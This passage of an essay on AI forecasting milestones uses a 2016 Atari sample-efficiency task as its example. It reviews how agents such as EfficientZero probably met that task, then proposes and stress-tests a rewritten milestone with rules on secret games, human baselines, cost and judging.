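Even a fair rule gives biased results if people apply it only to milestones that AI has just met, because nobody looks for faults in the others. Reviewers should therefore go through the whole list on a fixed date and publish how many changes made a milestone easier and how many made one harder. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a review with eight changes would make all eight milestones harder only about once in 256 times. Reviewers should have to explain such a result, though it wouldn't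 prove bias, since one new method can make a whole list too easy.

Revisers should also leave old forecasts alone. Gil discusses several ways to change a question that is already open. When little is at stake, a site can often just edit the text. Otherwise it can open a new question and either keep the old one running or close it to new forecasts and later score it as written. Closing it is usually better for a stale milestone, because forecasters get the scores they earned and can focus on the better question. Running both for a while, though, shows how much the wording matters.

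Researchers who repeat a survey also have to choose between keeping the old questions and revising them. Grace and colleagues made only minor edits to the old tasks, for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues reworded "feasible" and also changed the periods they offered respondents, from 10, 20 and 50 years to 1, 5 and 10. Each change may have been an improvement, but making both at once makes it harder to tell which one affected the answers.

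### An Atari milestone and the concern behind it

One of the 2016 tasks is a good one to rewrite because AI has probably met it and hardly anyone noticed. It requires an AI system to outperform human novices on half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play, with "no game specific knowledge". The combined 2016 forecast gave AI an even chance of doing this by about the start of 2023.

The task's description includes no stated concern, but Grace and colleagues later listed the task among those that would imply substantial progress in sample efficiency. In plain words, the concern is whether AI can learn new things as fast as people. A system that learned that fast might take over a job after a few days of training at the firm, even if nobody had collected thousands of examples of that job.

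The link between the task and the concern was reasonable in 2016, because game-playing programs usually started learning each game from scratch. A program could learn dozens of games in 20 minutes each only if its learning method was very good.

### How AI probably met it

DeepMind's 2015 program beat professional testers on 47% of Atari games, but it needed hundreds of hours of play. In 2021 researchers at Tsinghua University and Berkeley published EfficientZero, which practiced each of 26 games for two hours. It learned to predict the results of its actions and used those predictions to look several moves ahead, somewhat as Deep Blue did, but without being given the rules. Its gain over random play averaged 1.9 times that of a professional tester, and it at least matched the tester in more than half of the games. The Decoder reports that a later agent, Bigger, Better, Faster, also mastered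 26 Atari games in two hours, matching human efficiency.

Two hours is six times the 20-minute limit. If EfficientZero improved at a steady rate, it would have reached about 30% of the tester's level after 20 minutes. A novice might do no better, but the survey did not define a novice, and the researchers compared their agent with testers. The 26 games are fewer than half of the 57 researchers usually use, and they do not include Montezuma's Revenge.

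A judge who required a demonstration would therefore call the task unmet, as Levermore did. But the survey's condition was only that a leading lab could do it within a year. In *Atari early*, Grace (2020) applied that condition to the related task of beating professional testers at all Atari games, after Agent57 succeeded on the usual 57. Grace decided that respondents had probably meant all games for the Atari 2600 console, and judged that a well-resourced lab could manage them within a year. AI Impacts then waited a few weeks in case anyone found a problem with this verdict. By similar reasoning, the 20-minute task was probably feasible by the end of 2021, about a year ahead of the combined forecast.

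### What pretraining and agents changed

EfficientZero's result was evidence about learning because the system had no other source of knowledge about the games. The condition "no game specific knowledge" is as hard to apply to a pretrained model as the limit on SAT exams, but without that condition a model could pass by remembering walkthroughs.

Agents also make "20 minutes of training play time" unclear. An agent could watch a game for two minutes, write its own copy of it, and practice on the copy for a thousand simulated hours. A developer could run a hundred copies of the agent for 20 minutes each and pool what they learned. A slow reasoning model might need the game to pause before every move, so that 20 minutes of play took a whole day. The survey's wording didn't need to cover these cases in 2016, when most game-playing systems were neural networks trained from scratch.

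### A new draft

The new milestone reads: *An AI system reaches the median score of human novices on at least 20 of 40 unseen games, after no more practice than the novices had.* The rules specify the details that the milestone leaves out.

- **Concern (December 2026).** Whether AI can learn an unfamiliar task with as little practice as people need.
- **Games.** A tester with no ties to AI developers commissions 40 new games from at least eight teams. Half of them require quick reactions. The tester keeps them secret and uses each set for one round of tests.
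- **Human baseline.** For each game, 25 randomly chosen adults practice for 20 minutes and then play for 10 minutes for a score. Each person plays five games, without AI help, and earns more for higher scores.
- **Practice.** The system gets the same instructions and the same 20 minutes, which the tester measures in game time and adds up across all copies of the system. Like the people, it plays in groups of five games and may remember the earlier ones.
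- **Tools.** The system may use any harness and any software, including programs it writes itself. It may not use the game's code or get help from people. Its developer may not adjust it between games.
- **Cost.** Running the system costs at most $1,500 per game in 2026 dollars, not counting its earlier training.
- **Entries.** Every six months the tester runs the three leading public systems, whether or not their developers agree. A developer may enter one more system per round.
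- **Judges.** A council of five settles disputes and gives written reasons, after a four-week period for objections. If nobody has run the test for a year, the council can declare the milestone met when it is 75% confident that a public system would pass. It can refuse a pass if it shows that the system can't learn some comparable task that most people learn in 20 minutes.
- **Date.** The milestone counts as met on the day of the successful run or, if the council rules without a test, on the day the system came out.
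- **Review.** Reviewers meet on January 1, 2029 and every two years after that. They may change anything except the concern. They judge old forecasts by the old wording, and the tester uses both versions for one round.

The old wording restricts the system's prior knowledge, which outsiders can't check. The biggest change in the draft is that it restricts the games instead, which the tester can control. This is also fairer to AI, because people bring prior knowledge to a new game too, such as what a key is for.

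An average person would beat the median novice on about half the games, so a score of 20 out of 40 corresponds to learning about as well as an average person. Using 40 games limits the effect of luck. A system that reaches the median on 60% of such games in the long run would pass 93% of the time, and one that does so on 40% would pass 13% of the time. The draft limits entries because a developer who could enter the weaker system in five rounds at once would have an even chance of passing at least one.

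People are paid to play because bored players make a poor baseline. When 18 beginners played Pong for an experiment in Slovenia, the organizers noticed that they became bored and demotivated. The baseline for one set of games would take 500 hours of paid play.

The cost limit is loose because the milestone is meant to measure how fast AI learns, not what it costs. Thirty minutes of play at four decisions per second is 7,200 decisions. Each call in GPT-6 Astra's Portal run cost at most 18 cents, and at that price 7,200 decisions would cost about $1,300. A slow and expensive model can therefore take part, but it can't explore thousands of alternatives at every step. Testing three systems would cost at most $180,000 per round, and somebody has to commit that money in advance.

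### Trying the draft on four systems

A writer can pay outsiders to look for faults in a draft. Gil mentions that the prediction market Polymarket has offered bounties of hundreds of dollars for flaws in resolution criteria. It is cheaper to start by checking the draft against systems whose abilities people already know, preferably one from each paradigm.

| System | Old wording | New draft |
|---|---|---|
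| Deep Blue (1997) | Fails | Fails |
| MuZero (2019) | Fails | Fails |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Depends on what counts as knowledge of a game | Almost certainly fails |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Depends on what counts as knowledge of a game | Could go either way |

Deep Blue could not have made sense of an unfamiliar game on a screen.

MuZero, DeepMind's 2019 agent and the basis for EfficientZero, learned Atari games without being given the rules. But its best results took 20 billion frames of play per game, more than ten years at normal speed and about 280,000 times what the draft allows. Agent57 had a different design, with a form of memory, rewards for exploring and a controller that set when to stop exploring, but MIT Technology Review still used it to illustrate how narrow such systems were, since most could do only one thing well.

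GPT-4 could probably have recited advice about many Atari games, but that would not have helped it play new games. GPT-5.5, a much later model, made almost no progress in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so GPT-4 is very unlikely to have reached the median on 20 games.

With the better of its two harnesses, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, where quick reactions don't matter. If it did as well on the draft's 20 slower games, it would reach the median on about 19 of them, and whether it met the milestone would depend on whether it could learn a single fast game. The draft is therefore a test to run now. A forecasting question for the 2030s should require more, such as reaching the level of the best tenth of novices on 30 games.

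### Where the draft could still fail

Games are the weakest part of the test's link to the concern. They give a score within minutes, while a new employee may wait months to find out whether a decision was good. A successor to EfficientZero might pass the test and still be unable to learn without a score. The council could refuse that pass, but only if it thought of the right comparable task. It would be safer to add a few tasks from outside games, such as learning to use an unfamiliar accounting program, and report their results separately until the first review.

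Developers could also train a system on the general task of learning new games. The agent that finished Cyberpunk 2077 had practiced on 134 other games, and a company could generate millions of small ones. Its system would then have seen something similar to almost any game the tester could commission, and a pass would reflect a lot of practice at learning games. The tester can respond by making the games stranger, but this may become a contest between tester and developer.

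Keeping the games secret is also hard. The leading models run on their developers' computers, so every test reveals the games to the developers, and each set is therefore used for only one round. A future system that keeps learning from all its users would create a worse problem, because it might change between the first game and the last, and nobody could say exactly which version had passed.

The judges may also fail if the tester runs out of money. The council would then have to rely on its power to rule without a test. After a few years without test results, members would mostly be judging from reports about other benchmarks, so their verdict would be about as reliable as a vote.

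### A checklist

The same list works for judging an old milestone, by checking which items its writer left out.

1. Write down the concern, the date, and the decision that depends on it.
2. State the linking assumption. Then describe the simplest system that could meet the milestone without the concern having arrived.
3. Find out who will run the test and who will pay for it, and decide what happens if nobody does.
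4. Restrict the tasks where you can, instead of the system's past training.
5. Specify the tools, memory, number of attempts and cost.
6. Say which people set the human standard, in what year, and with what help.
7. Name the judges and how sure they must be, and give them a way to say no as well as yes.
8. Try the wording on one system from each paradigm, and on an imaginary one that works differently from all of them.
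9. Set a review date, and score old forecasts by the old wording.
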